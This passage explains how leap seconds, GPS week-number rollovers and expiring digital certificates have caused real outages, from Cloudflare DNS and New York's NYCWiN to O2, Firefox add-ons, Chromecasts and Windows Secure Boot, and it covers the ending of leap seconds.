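- A machine inserted the leap second only if its time server had told it to. Without that notice its clock was simply a second fast until NTP corrected it, and a correction made by setting the clock also updated the timers.
- Many programs never made short waits against the wall clock. They used the monotonic clock or slept for longer than a second.
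- Google had adjusted its clocks gradually over many hours, so its machines had no extra second to insert.

These differences kept the fault from disabling Linux servers in general, even though the servers had all received nearly the same time. A company that ran the same Java program on every server had little of this protection.

### A negative duration at Cloudflare

Linux developers had fixed the timer fault long before the leap second of 31 December 2016. The kernel repeated a second as intended that day, but a program that could not handle the repetition caused a failure.

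Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. It also provides DNS, the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address of a server. Graham-Cumming explains what went wrong in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*. Some customers give Cloudflare another name instead of an address, in a CNAME record, so Cloudflare's DNS program has to look that name up. It can send the query to several internal servers and prefers the ones that have been answering fastest. It measured their speed by subtracting the time before each query from the time after it.

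Take a question sent 2 milliseconds before the clock went back, with an answer that took 5 milliseconds. The program would have calculated:

$$1{,}483{,}228{,}799.003 - 1{,}483{,}228{,}799.998 = -0.995 \text{ seconds}$$

The answer seemed to have arrived almost a second before the question. The program did not use single measurements directly but combined them into a running average, and a few negative values were enough to pull that average below zero. As an illustration, suppose the average stood at 5 milliseconds and each new measurement counted for one part in 300. Two measurements of −995 milliseconds would change it as follows:

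$$5 + \frac{-995 - 5}{300} \approx 1.7, \qquad 1.7 + \frac{-995 - 1.7}{300} \approx -1.7$$

Cloudflare had tuned its servers to answer within a few milliseconds, so their calculated average response time was closer to zero, and more likely to go negative, than that of slower servers.

In the last step, the program made a random choice weighted by speed. It passed the average to a function in the Go programming language that picks a random whole number below a given limit. If the limit is negative, no such number exists, and the function stops with an error called a panic. Cloudflare's program caught the panic and kept running, but the visitor's lookup failed.

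At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare were affected, and less than 1% of all web requests ran into an error. Only customers with CNAME records were at risk, and only a small number of machines across 102 data centres went wrong. The repair took much longer than the second that had made it necessary:

| Time on 1 January 2017 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | Lookups begin to fail |
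| 00:10 | Engineers are called in |
| 00:34 | They confirm the problem |
| 00:55 | A correction works on one machine |
| 01:03 | It works in one test data centre |
| 01:23 | Engineers install it in the worst-hit data centre |
| 01:48 | They begin installing it everywhere |
| 02:50 | Most of the affected data centres have it |
| 06:45 | The last failures end |

The repair changed one character, so that if time appeared to have run backwards, the program would discard its measurements of the servers' speeds and start again. Engineers then restarted the DNS servers to clear the bad averages.

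A monotonic clock would have prevented the whole sequence, but Go did not offer programmers one at the time. Its developers added monotonic readings to the standard time function in version 1.9, released in August 2017. Programs that subtracted two times in the usual way benefited once they were rebuilt with the new version, with no changes to their code.

Cloudflare's failure was as sudden as those of 2012 but much smaller, partly because it affected only machines with a lookup in progress when the clock went back. The program also confined each error to one lookup, whereas the loops in 2012 took processor time from everything else on the machine.

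### Spreading the second over a day

Google's gradual adjustment is called smearing. The company began doing it in 2008. For a period around the leap second, its time servers report very slightly slow time, so that computers absorb the extra second a little at a time and never repeat one. If the smear lasts from noon to noon, the clocks have to lose one second in a day:

$$\frac{1}{86{,}400} \approx 0.0000116 = 11.6 \text{ parts per million}$$

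This is close to the rate at which NTP commonly corrects ordinary clock drift, so very few programs are likely to be affected. Time always moves forward and every minute has 60 seconds, so neither the Linux timer code nor Cloudflare's subtraction would have had to handle anything unusual.

While the smear lasts, though, the clock is wrong. It falls behind UTC until the leap second, when the real time scale takes its extra second all at once, and then it is ahead:

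| UTC | Smeared clock |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00, the day before | Correct |
| 18:00:00 | 0.25 seconds slow |
| 23:59:60, start of the leap second | 0.5 seconds slow |
| 00:00:00 | 0.5 seconds fast |
| 06:00:00 | 0.25 seconds fast |
| 12:00:00 | Correct |

An error of half a second makes no difference to a person reading a web page, but it is far too large for stock exchanges. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC, and a clock that smears a leap second over 24 hours would exceed that limit after about nine seconds.

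A second difficulty is that no standard set how long a smear should last or when it should begin. According to Scientific American's *International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second*, some developers ignored the official method and made their own arrangements. For the 2016 leap second, Google smeared over 20 hours and Amazon over 24, both centred on midnight, so their clocks differed by up to about 80 milliseconds. Meta has described a 17-hour smear that starts after the leap second, so a clock following it would be half a second ahead of Amazon's at midnight.

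Smearing made each operator's own network safer, but the networks no longer agreed on the time, so companies that exchange time-stamped messages can find that a message seems to have arrived before it left. If a computer gets its time from both a smeared server and an ordinary one, the two can disagree by up to half a second, and NTP may reject one or switch between them. An operator therefore has to use the same smear on all its machines or not smear at all, and its partners need to know which it does.

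### A second that nobody has ever removed

All 27 leap seconds so far have added a second. The old rules also allowed for removing a second if the Earth ran ahead of the atomic clocks, and in recent years that became a real possibility. The Earth's rotation is slowing over the long run, but it has sped up slightly since about 2016, partly because of movements of groundwater and ice.

With a negative leap second, clocks would go straight from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00, and Unix time would skip a number instead of repeating one. A duration measured across the gap would be a second too long rather than negative, so a server that answered in 5 milliseconds would seem to have taken 1,005. A program with a one-second limit might treat the server as failed and send its traffic elsewhere. A program that checked for exactly 23:59:59 would never find it. Experience with added seconds helps little, because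 many of these faults are in code that no real leap second has ever triggered.

Patrizia Tavella, who directs the time department at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), told Scientific American that waiting until 2035 to change the rules would carry a 30% risk of a negative leap second. When the BIPM asked users whether they could accept that risk, users said even 10% was too much. The 30% figure came from a 2025 workshop that included experts on the Earth's rotation, according to an excerpt from the proposal quoted by the journalist Evan Schuman.

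Forecasts of the Earth's rotation are not very reliable, however. BIPM's *Recent insights into the Earth rotation rate unveil possible consequences* (2024) summarises a paper in *Nature* which found that melting polar ice was delaying the need for a negative leap second. Water from the poles spreads towards the equator and slows the Earth, as a spinning skater slows by stretching out their arms. The paper predicted that a negative leap second would be needed around 2029, three years later than without the recent melting. A year after the paper, the workshop thought it more likely than not that none would be needed even by 2035.

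The proposal also said that industry would have to spend about as much on preparing for a negative leap second as it had on the millennium bug. The comparison gives only a rough idea of scale, because estimates of the earlier spending vary widely, and it came from people arguing for the change. Operators that already smear leap seconds could handle a removed second by running their clocks slightly fast for a day. Smaller organisations and owners of old industrial equipment would have a harder time, and may not know how their software behaves until the second is removed.

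### The decision to stop

The General Conference on Weights and Measures, in which governments decide on units and time scales, took up the problem in 2022. BIPM's *Resolution 4* provided for raising the permitted difference between UT1 and UTC "in, or before, 2035" and called for a new limit that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century. According to TechSpot's *Software engineers and timekeepers rejoice*, only Russia and Belarus did not support it. Belarus abstained, and Russia objected that its GLONASS navigation satellites have leap seconds built into the way they work.

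The risk of a negative leap second then brought the date forward by eight years. The CIPM is the committee that prepares the conference's decisions, and its minutes, *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026), record that most national representatives wanted the change as fast as possible. On 15 October 2026, a majority of member states meeting at Versailles adopted the resolution *On the technical actions needed to ensure the continuity of UTC*. Dickinson links to it as Resolution 4 of the 2026 conference, but *No more leap seconds! Timekeeping is officially changing* (Whitt, 2026) links to it as Resolution 5.

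Starting on 20 May 2027, the resolution lets UTC and UT1 drift up to one hour apart before they must be corrected, so leap seconds, positive or negative, will no longer be necessary.

Estimates of how long that will take vary widely. Whitt expects centuries, while 钟 (2026), in *国际计量局通过决议*, cites experts who think it could take more than 3,000 years. Dickinson's figure for the slowing of the Earth allows a rough check. If days are exactly 86,400 seconds long now and lengthen by 2.3 milliseconds per century, the gap after *t* centuries is:

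$$\frac{0.0023 \times 36{,}525 \times t^2}{2} \approx 42\,t^2 \text{ seconds}$$

The gap reaches 3,600 seconds when *t* is a little over 9, or in about 900 years. A figure of 3,000 years makes sense only if the Earth slows much less than that, or if someone has assumed that the gap grows at a steady rate.

Astronomers have the most obvious reason to object, because they need to know which way the Earth is facing. The sky appears to turn by 15 arcseconds each second, or about 1/120 of the width of the full Moon. Under the old rule, a telescope program could use UTC in place of UT1 and never be wrong by more than that. Once the gap between the two reaches a minute, the same program will point half a Moon's width away from its target. A navigator finding longitude from the stars would be wrong by about 460 metres at the equator for every second of uncorrected difference.

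Observers can look up the difference between the two time scales and correct for it, as precise observatories already do. David Herald of the International Occultation Timing Association, whose members time when one object in the sky passes in front of another, told Dickinson he sees an advantage in the change. Astronomers will be able to give the time of an event such as an eclipse of one of Jupiter's moons reliably years ahead, without guessing how many leap seconds will come first. Predicting where a solar eclipse will be visible will be just as difficult as before, since that depends on the Earth's rotation under any system.

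Civil time already follows the Sun only loosely, which weakens another objection to abolition, that the two should stay aligned. Sundials and clocks can differ by nearly 17 minutes at some times of year because of the Earth's tilt and oval orbit. Summer time and the width of time zones add much more. Without leap seconds, clocks would drift by about half a minute in a lifetime, which is too little for most people to notice.

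The practical objections concern equipment designed for a small gap between UT1 and UTC. Some radio stations broadcast the difference in a code that covers only −0.9 to +0.9 seconds. The CIPM's minutes describe a plan to keep sending the fraction of a second this way and to supply the whole seconds by other means. Stations have until 2040 to update their codes, and some will stop sending the difference when it passes one second. Satellite navigation providers won't need an update for decades. Even so, according to the minutes, some member states might still have concerns.

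Ending leap seconds therefore removes one time trigger and creates a smaller one. A receiver or program that can store only a fraction of a second of difference between UTC and time measured by the Earth's rotation will work until the difference exceeds that limit, like 1990s programs that stored years as two digits. But its owners cannot look up the failure date, because it depends on how fast the Earth turns in the meantime. They can test for the fault now by giving the equipment a difference of two seconds.

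## GPS week-number rollovers

Unlike leap seconds, GPS rollovers can be predicted decades ahead. GPS satellites broadcast the date as a count of weeks, and in their original civil signal that count returns to zero, or rolls over, every 1,024 weeks (about 19.6 years). This has happened twice, in August 1999 and April 2019. The designers chose the size of the counter in the 1970s, and the official signal specification has included a note about the rollover since at least 1993, according to Septentrio's *All You Need to Know about the GPS / GNSS Week Number Rollover*. The faults are in receivers and connected software that convert the count to the wrong calendar date.

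### From week number to date

A satellite sends the time in two parts: the week number and the number of seconds since that week began. The week number has ten binary digits (bits), enough for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, from 0 to 1,023. Week 0 began on Sunday 6 January 1980. If *w* is the broadcast number and *k* is the number of rollovers so far, the current week began on:

$$\text{6 January 1980} + 7 \times (w + 1024k) \text{ days}$$

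The GPS signal contains the week number but not the number of times it has rolled over. *GPS week number roll-over workaround* (2019), a guide from the receiver-chip maker u-blox, gives an example in which week number 10 could mean 16 March 1980, 31 October 1999 or 16 June 2019.

Some very old receivers settle the matter by always adding 1,024, since their makers knew that the first rollover was over. That worked until the second:

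| Actual date | Broadcast week | Week after adding 1,024 | Date the receiver reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 6 April 2019 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 6 April 2019 |
| Sunday 7 April 2019 | 0 | 1,024 | 22 August 1999 |

The receiver's date is 7,168 days behind. Because that is a whole number of weeks, the receiver still gives the right day of the week and time of day, which makes the mistake easier to miss.

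GPS time does not include leap seconds, and by 2019 it was 18 seconds ahead of UTC. The rollover therefore came at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had given aircraft operators this time three days earlier in a notice titled *Global Positioning System (GPS) Week Number Rollover Event*.

### Right place, wrong day

A receiver finds its position by measuring how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Three would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, but the fourth lets it correct the cheap one it has. An error of a billionth of a second changes a measured distance by about 30 centimetres. But the calculation depends on the time within the week, so a receiver whose date is wrong by exactly 1,024 weeks still finds the right position.

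U-blox receivers output the calendar date only for the user and do not need it to navigate. Meinberg's *GPS Week Number Rollover* explains that receivers used only for navigation work from time differences, so a rollover affects them little, but a receiver that sets other machines' clocks needs the correct date.

Some manufacturers warned that a rollover could affect navigation as well as dates. GPS receivers store an almanac, which gives the satellites' approximate future positions and carries a week number. Honeywell's *Service Information Letter Briefing GPS Week Rollover* (2019) warned that a receiver that misread the week would fail to recognise newer almanacs and might take longer to find satellites. A service bulletin for older flight management systems, *Possible Loss of Approach Capability affecting legacy GPS* (2019), listed a unit that could lose its approach capability, which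 pilots use when lining up to land. The UK Maritime & Coastguard Agency's *Safety Bulletin 13* (2019) warned of errors in both position and time. However, the main failures reported in April 2019 involved wrong dates and lost connections rather than position errors on ships or aircraft.

### The quiet rollover of 1999

The first rollover came on 21 August 1999. The day before, Boeing (1999) announced that tests of its airborne systems had found no safety problem. It also said that none of its aircraft relied on GPS alone to navigate. Carl Bussjaeger, a former telecommunications technician who monitored network clocks that night, told Tom's Guide (*GPS Flaw*, 2019) that he saw no errors. The clocks used GPS only for occasional correction and could run for days without it.

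That was reassuring about telephone networks in 1999 but less so about 2019, when many more systems took their time from GPS. Bill Malik of the security company Trend Micro said in March 2019 that he would not fly on the day of the second rollover. He overestimated the danger to flights, but he also listed public-safety and traffic systems among those at risk, and he was right about those in New York.

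### New York loses its wireless network

In April 2018, a year before the rollover, the Department of Homeland Security reported in *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event* that some devices had failed tests of it. The department urged American organisations to find out where they depended on GPS for the time, ask the manufacturers about the rollover and update their devices' firmware (the software stored inside them).

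New York City ran a private wireless network called NYCWiN, which police, fire, transport and other departments used to send data. The contractor Northrop Grumman had built it for about $500 million, and it had been fully operational since 2009. Because it was a 3G network, its radio sites needed very closely matched clocks to hand connections to one another, so each site had a GPS receiver to keep time.

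The *New York Times*, as quoted in Inglis's *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7* (2019), reported that New York City's NYCWiN network went dark at 7:59 p.m. on Saturday 6 April, the minute of the rollover. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which the city commissioned, describes a more gradual failure. At the rollover, the control centre began to receive alerts that sites had lost their lock on the satellites. Although all the receivers shared a trigger, the sites kept running on stored time and location data and dropped out one by one during the night as those data expired.

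According to StateScoop, Northrop Grumman waited almost three hours before telling the city's technology department. Telling it sooner would probably not have prevented the outage, because someone had to visit every site to install new firmware. The city did not fully restore the network until 17 April.

New York City transport officials lost contact with the traffic lights at 12,389 intersections, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* (2019). They could not reprogram the lights or tell when one had broken unless somebody reported it. The outage also affected 40 police licence-plate readers and the wireless readers for water meters, according to the Associated Press (2019). It disrupted the city's payroll system and cut off some parks and sanitation offices from their departments.

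A spokeswoman for the mayor told Government Technology that there had been "no impacts on city functioning" (*Audit of NYC Wireless Network Crash Outlines Causes Fixes*). Gartner counted about ten affected agencies. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because agencies had workarounds and the police and fire departments had already begun moving critical systems to commercial networks.

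The corrected firmware had been on sale before the rollover, but Gartner found that nobody had told the city about it. Gartner put much of the blame on the network's long decline. NYCWiN cost more than $40 million a year to run, and in January 2016 the city had told agencies to leave it by June 2019. Several were late. Owners can easily stop maintaining a system they expect to switch off soon, and the rollover came before the city had shut NYCWiN down.

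### Aircraft, balloons and weather stations

Boeing confirmed that "a limited number of 787 airplanes" had displayed the wrong date, according to GPS World's *GPS Week Rollover grounds Aussie weather balloons, Boeing planes*. A photograph said to come from one of the cockpits in China showed the date as 22 August 1999. Simple Flying's *Multiple Boeing 787’s Get Grounded In China Due To GPS Issue* (2019) reported that at least 15 of the aircraft were grounded in China while airlines waited for a software fix. There were also reports of trouble with Boeing 777s, including one at the Dutch airline KLM.

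All the cases GPS World knew of involved Honeywell GPS systems. Inglis blamed flight management and navigation software that airlines had not updated. His explanation is consistent with Honeywell's notice from the month before, which said that tests had shown its GPS sensors would work as specified, because other software in the aircraft can convert the week number wrongly even when the sensor passes its tests.

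Australia's Bureau of Meteorology normally launches 56 weather balloons a day from 38 places. Each balloon carries an instrument package with a GPS tracker. On 7 April, after the rollover, the supplier told the bureau about a rollover fault, and the bureau stopped launching the next day. Inside GNSS put the interruption at a day or more. In the United States, 19 coastal and marine weather stations stopped reporting until workers could reach them. This worried forecasters in Alaska because bad weather was due that week.

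These are few failures for a system with millions of receivers. A smaller fault two months later may have caused more trouble for airlines. From 00:00 UTC on 9 June 2019, certain Collins Aerospace receivers stopped tracking satellites when crews switched them on, and airlines cancelled flights. Flying's *Collins GPS & ADS-B Receivers Struck By Failure Modes* quotes Collins, which traced the fault to a design error in how its software handled leap-second information in a routine satellite update. Collins told operators to leave the units off until the next update a week later. As in the rollover, the receivers had taken the same data from the same satellites at the same time, although the week counter was not involved.

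### Pivot weeks

Most manufacturers had avoided trouble in April 2019 by putting a pivot in the firmware, much as programmers did with two-digit years. The pivot is a week number *P*, usually from shortly before the firmware's release. The receiver assumes that the present cannot be earlier than *P* and picks the first week from then on that fits the broadcast number:

$$W = P + \big((w - P) \bmod 1024\big)$$

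Here "mod 1024" means the remainder, from 0 to 1,023, after dividing by 1,024. One u-blox firmware version from March 2011 has a pivot of 1,603, the week of 26 September 2010. When the counter returned to zero in April 2019, the formula correctly gave 1,603 + 445 = 2,048. The firmware will give correct dates for 1,024 weeks from its pivot, up to 11 May 2030. The next day the satellites will broadcast week number 579, the remainder will be zero, and the receiver's date will return to 26 September 2010.

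The pivot delays the failure and gives each product its own date. u-blox alone has seven:

| u-blox receivers | Firmware | Pivot week | First wrong day | Date reported instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.x | 1,460 | 15 August 2027 | 30 December 2007 |
| 5 and 6 | 6.x | 1,528 | 3 December 2028 | 19 April 2009 |
| 6 and 7 | 7.x | 1,603 | 12 May 2030 | 26 September 2010 |
| 6 and 7 | 1.x | 1,691 | 18 January 2032 | 3 June 2012 |
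| 8 and M8 | 2.0x | 1,756 | 17 April 2033 | 1 September 2013 |
| 8 and M8 | 3.0x | 1,867 | 3 June 2035 | 18 October 2015 |
| 8 and M8 | 3.5x | 1,936 | 28 September 2036 | 12 February 2017 |

Receivers with the same firmware and settings will still fail together, but the world's receivers will not all fail at once. This limits the damage on any one day but also removes the public warning. Governments on several continents told people about 6 April 2019, whereas the owner of a delivery van or a harbour crane is unlikely to hear about 12 May 2030 or to know which firmware their equipment uses. u-blox published its dates, but there is no complete list. A US Air Force notice, *2017 Public Interface Control Working Group and Forum*, said that the office responsible for GPS engineering did not know what software was in every receiver in use.

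Some of these private rollovers have already happened. *GPS Week Number Rollover*, a US government page, records that some equipment became faulty several months before or after the official date. Duncombe (2019), in *NOAA monitoring stations are off-line from a GPS Y2K moment*, reported that the American centre that runs weather buoys expected the April fault to recur in its buoys in July 2019. That October, Apple told iPhone 5 owners that maps, web browsing and online storage would stop working properly unless they updated their phones before 3 November, exactly 30 weeks after the public rollover.

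A program that reads a GPS receiver can add its own rollover date. gpsd is free software that passes data from GPS receivers to other programs, including those that run time servers. In October 2019 its maintainer, Gary Miller, changed code meant to catch implausible dates. The new check would have subtracted 1,024 from every week number after 2,180. On 24 October 2021, the first day of week 2,181, gpsd would have calculated the week as 1,157, which began on 10 March 2002.

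The fault was in GPSD versions 3.20 to 3.22, so it could appear even if the receiver was working perfectly and nothing unusual was scheduled for the satellites that day. Miller warned users in July 2021, and Zeimetz (2021) forwarded the warning to a security mailing list in *GPSD time will jump back 1024 weeks at after week=2180 (23-October-2021)*. Administrators were told to install version 3.23.1, which came out on 21 September and left them less than five weeks. Tok (2021) pointed out in *Keeping Track of Time* that many login systems compare the time on two machines, so a time server that jumped back to 2002 could lock people out of computers that had no GPS receiver.

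For receivers whose firmware can't be replaced, u-blox recommends that the program using the date add 7,168 days to any date before 7 April 2019. Customers can also send the receiver a new pivot, and u-blox suggests week 2,047. This delays the failure by eleven years for the oldest firmware in the table and by about two for the newest. However, all receivers with that setting will fail on the same day, 14 November 2038, instead of on different dates.

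### Thirteen bits, and November 2038

Newer GPS signals carry a redesigned message with 13 bits for the week number. That allows 2¹³ = 8,192 weeks, or 157 years, so the counter will not return to zero until 2137. The old signal keeps its ten-bit week number because existing receivers are designed to read that length.

An old receiver built for the original civil signal on L1 cannot switch to the longer count because it lacks the radio circuits to pick up the second GPS frequency, L2, and a firmware update cannot add them. Only later generations of satellites send the additional civil codes on L2, according to the signal specification, *IS-GPS-200N* (2022). A receiver's age does not reliably show whether it is affected. Tom's Guide wrote in 2019 that devices made in the previous decade used 13 bits, but the u-blox table includes firmware from 2017 that still needs a pivot. Receivers that also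 use Europe's Galileo or Russia's GLONASS satellites can get an unambiguous date from those.

The ten-bit counter next returns to zero on 20 November 2038, ten months after 32-bit Unix time overflows. In 2019 Inglis noted that the second at which this happens would depend on how many leap seconds were added before then. None have been added since, and leap seconds are ending, so GPS time should still be 18 seconds ahead of UTC and the rollover should again come at 23:59:42 UTC. A receiver with a pivot from 2026 firmware should pass that moment safely and fail in about 2046.

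## Expiry dates in certificates and AI services

Anyone can read a digital certificate's expiry date, whereas the owner of a GPS receiver may have no way to look up that receiver's own rollover date. Expired certificates have nevertheless shut down mobile networks, browser add-ons and television equipment.

A certificate is a file that links a name, such as a website's or a company's, to a public key. The owner of that name holds the matching private key and uses it to make digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. The certificate also contains two dates, "not before" and "not after", and the issuer's signature.

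### How a chain of certificates fails

A device cannot hold a list of every issuer, so its maker installs a few root certificates that it trusts by default. The owner of a root certificate uses its private key only every few years, to sign an intermediate certificate. The intermediate's key then signs end-entity certificates, which belong to individual websites, devices or pieces of software.

To check an end-entity certificate, a device finds the issuer's certificate, uses the public key in it to check the signature, and compares the end-entity certificate's dates with its own clock. It repeats this for each issuer's certificate until it reaches a root it already trusts. If one certificate along the way has expired and there is no other route to a trusted root, the check fails.

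What happens when a certificate expires depends on the software. A browser usually shows a warning, which the visitor can often click past. Other programs won't open the file or make the connection, and some crash. The keys still work after expiry, so a program that doesn't check the date will run as usual.

An expired end-entity certificate affects one website or device, but when an intermediate certificate expires, every certificate below it stops working, including end-entity certificates with years left to run.

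### The certificate inside Ericsson's software

At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services. *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the communications regulator Ofcom, traces the failure to software from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson that manages phones' connections as they move around the network. Ericsson had built a certificate into the software, which failed when the certificate expired.

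In Japan, SoftBank's network centre detected the same fault at 13:39 local time, or 04:39 in Britain. According to SoftBank's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles*, the fault hit every Ericsson packet switch (a machine that directs mobile data) in both Tokyo and Osaka. The switches in both cities ran the same software, so neither set could take over from the other. Phones that lost their 4G connection then crowded onto the 3G network and slowed it down. Ericsson told SoftBank that operators' networks in 11 countries had failed at the same time.

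The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, or about 32 million people including customers of companies that resell its service, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. SoftBank restored service in under four and a half hours by returning to an older version of the software, while O2 took almost 23 hours. Engineers from O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages so that returning phones would not overload the network.

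Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) explains that only two versions of the software were at fault. The Australian operator Telstra, another Ericsson customer, had no trouble.

Ofcom cleared O2 of breaking its obligations. Nobody had told the company that the software contained a fixed certificate, and the regulator thought it would not have been technically or commercially feasible for O2 to do more. That may be fair to O2, but the industry could have tested for the fault. Year 2000 teams had routinely run systems with the clock set forward. SoftBank had been using the software for only nine months when it failed, so a test with the clock set one year ahead would probably have exposed the problem. Ofcom now expects operators to ask suppliers how they manage certificates in critical software.

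### Firefox add-ons

In 2019, the Firefox browser had over 15,000 add-ons, for tasks such as blocking advertisements. Each had its own end-entity certificate, but nearly all relied on a single intermediate certificate, which expired just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May. *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes how Mozilla, the browser's developer, dealt with the resulting outage.

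Firefox rechecked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user. If those times were spread evenly, a quarter of running browsers would have lost their add-ons within six hours and the rest over the following 18. The delay let Mozilla protect some users by sending their browsers an instruction to skip the check.

Mozilla knew the certificate was about to expire and had generated a replacement, but the staff who ran the signing system believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) explains that after an earlier outage Mozilla had stopped Firefox from checking the expiry dates of end-entity certificates, but Firefox still checked those of intermediate certificates. Nobody had tested the browser with its clock set to a future date.

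Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate because signing every add-on again would have taken too long. The new certificate had the same name and public key as the old one, so the existing add-on signatures still matched. The root certificate's private key was on a device kept offline for security, and an engineer had to drive to it. Mozilla began sending out the fix in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later.

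Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored. Completing the repair took weeks and required eight versions of the fix and six small Firefox releases, according to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019).

### Chromecasts

A Chromecast is a small Google device that plays video or music sent from a phone or computer. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and the related Chromecast Audio stopped working with Google's apps. A programmer known on Reddit as tchebb traced the fault to an intermediate certificate valid for ten years. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025) reports the analysis, which also found that first-generation devices had a 20-year certificate and still worked.

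The phone or computer checks the certificate's expiry date against its own clock, as Mensfeld found independently. Some owners could therefore set up a Chromecast by moving the phone's date back to 8 March. Apps without Google's check, such as the video player VLC, still worked, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*.

The code that checks certificates in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, apparently ignored expiry dates until 2016. If so, the ten-year limit was harmless when Google issued the certificate, and began to matter only when a programmer later added a proper expiry check.

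Google began sending out a fix on 13 March and declared the disruption resolved on 17 March (Google, 2025). It did not say how many devices had failed. Cluley (2025) reports in *Borked Chromecasts are beginning to receive their update* that the new certificate authority is valid until 2045.

### Repairs that cannot reach the device

Owners who had reset their Chromecasts to factory settings, a standard remedy for most faults, had to wait longer for a fix. A reset erases the device's Wi-Fi password, so the owner has to set it up again with Google's Home app. The app rejected the device because of the expired certificate, so the device could not get online to download the new one. Google had to update the app instead, and the update did not reach all users until 20 March.

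A device should accept new software only from its maker, which it usually recognises by a certificate. Once a certificate needed for that check or for the connection has expired, the device rejects the repair as well. Turning off the check would allow the repair, but it could also allow an attacker's software. Mozilla avoided this problem because Firefox could accept a repair signed with the new intermediate certificate, although Mozilla could not repair some very old versions this way.

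Windows PCs face the same problem in 2027. They recognise Microsoft's update servers using certificates that expire on 17 May and 19 June that year. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) explains that the replacements come in ordinary monthly updates. A laptop that is put away before it receives the relevant update and used again in July 2027 will not connect to Windows Update, and its owner will have to download the update manually from another Microsoft site. Companies that distribute updates from their own servers can avoid this.

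### Secure Boot in 2026

Microsoft had a much larger certificate replacement to finish in 2026. Secure Boot, a PC feature, checks the signatures on start-up software before Windows loads. Since Microsoft introduced it, all Windows devices have had the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011, in their firmware. Notebookcheck lists their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. The first to expire authorises changes to the PC's lists of trusted and banned start-up software, and the last signs the program that starts Windows.

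Microsoft sent the new certificates out gradually because a mistake in firmware can stop a machine from starting, and there were millions of different combinations of hardware and settings. According to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates*, a device received them only after it had shown enough signs of updating successfully. The rollout stayed cautious for about two years, and Microsoft extended it to most supported consumer PCs only in June 2026, as Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026) reported. Administrators had to update servers themselves.

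The work was not complete when the first certificate expired. In a message to administrators, copied by the IT company itelio, Microsoft said many organisations had finished and encouraged the others to keep going. Advice for people whose devices could not be updated came out on 29 June, five days after the first expiry, according to Microsoft's *Updates and announcements* (2026). Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026) reports that in July Microsoft blocked the update on some devices where it was failing.

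Missing the deadline had mild effects. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC that misses it still starts and gets ordinary Windows updates, but no longer receives new protections for the start-up stage. Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates* (2026) gave the same account on 31 October, after all three dates had passed.

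The 2026 expiry therefore tested Microsoft's design better than its rollout. PCs would have kept starting with or without the new certificates, so the fact that they did is weak evidence that the replacements arrived. The harm from a missed replacement may come later, when criminals find a flaw in a start-up program and Microsoft cannot add that program to the banned list on PCs without the new certificates. The new certificates should last until 2038, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Explains What Happens if PCs Miss June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline*. 32-bit Unix time and the old GPS week counter also run out that year.

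### Shorter lifetimes

Websites are moving towards much more frequent expiry. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree rules for public website certificates, voted in April 2025 to cut their maximum life from 398 days to 47. Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, recorded 25 of 30 issuers in favour, with the rest abstaining. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule, to which the last column adds the minimum number of renewals:

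| Certificate issued | Maximum life | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

Issuers will also have to check more often that a customer controls the website's name. They were allowed to reuse a check for up to 398 days, and *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) set out a reduction to 10 days.

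A short certificate lifetime limits the damage from a stolen private key, and from a certificate that is still valid after a website has changed owners. Someone who renews a certificate once a year can forget, or leave the company without passing on how to do it. Few people will renew one by hand every six weeks, so short lifetimes force organisations to automate the task, and a fault in the automation should show up within weeks rather than years.

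Shorter certificate lifetimes also require more renewals, each of which can fail. A company with 1,000 certificates makes about 920 renewals a year if they last 398 days and about 7,800 if they last 47. If one renewal in a thousand fails unnoticed, the company goes from roughly one outage a year to eight. Automation therefore has to be more than eight times as reliable as the old method to keep outages from increasing. It can also introduce a new shared fault, because one broken renewal program can let all of a company's certificates expire within a few weeks, or in one night if it renews them together instead of at random times.

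Small websites may have the most trouble with shorter certificate lifetimes. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer, called the last cut, from 100 days to 47, "too drastic" and feared that sites unable to automate renewal would give up encrypted connections. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's statement and adds that part of the reason is that browsers give only a subtle warning about unencrypted sites. A site with an expired certificate could therefore look less alarming to visitors if its owner removed encryption, even though it would be less safe.

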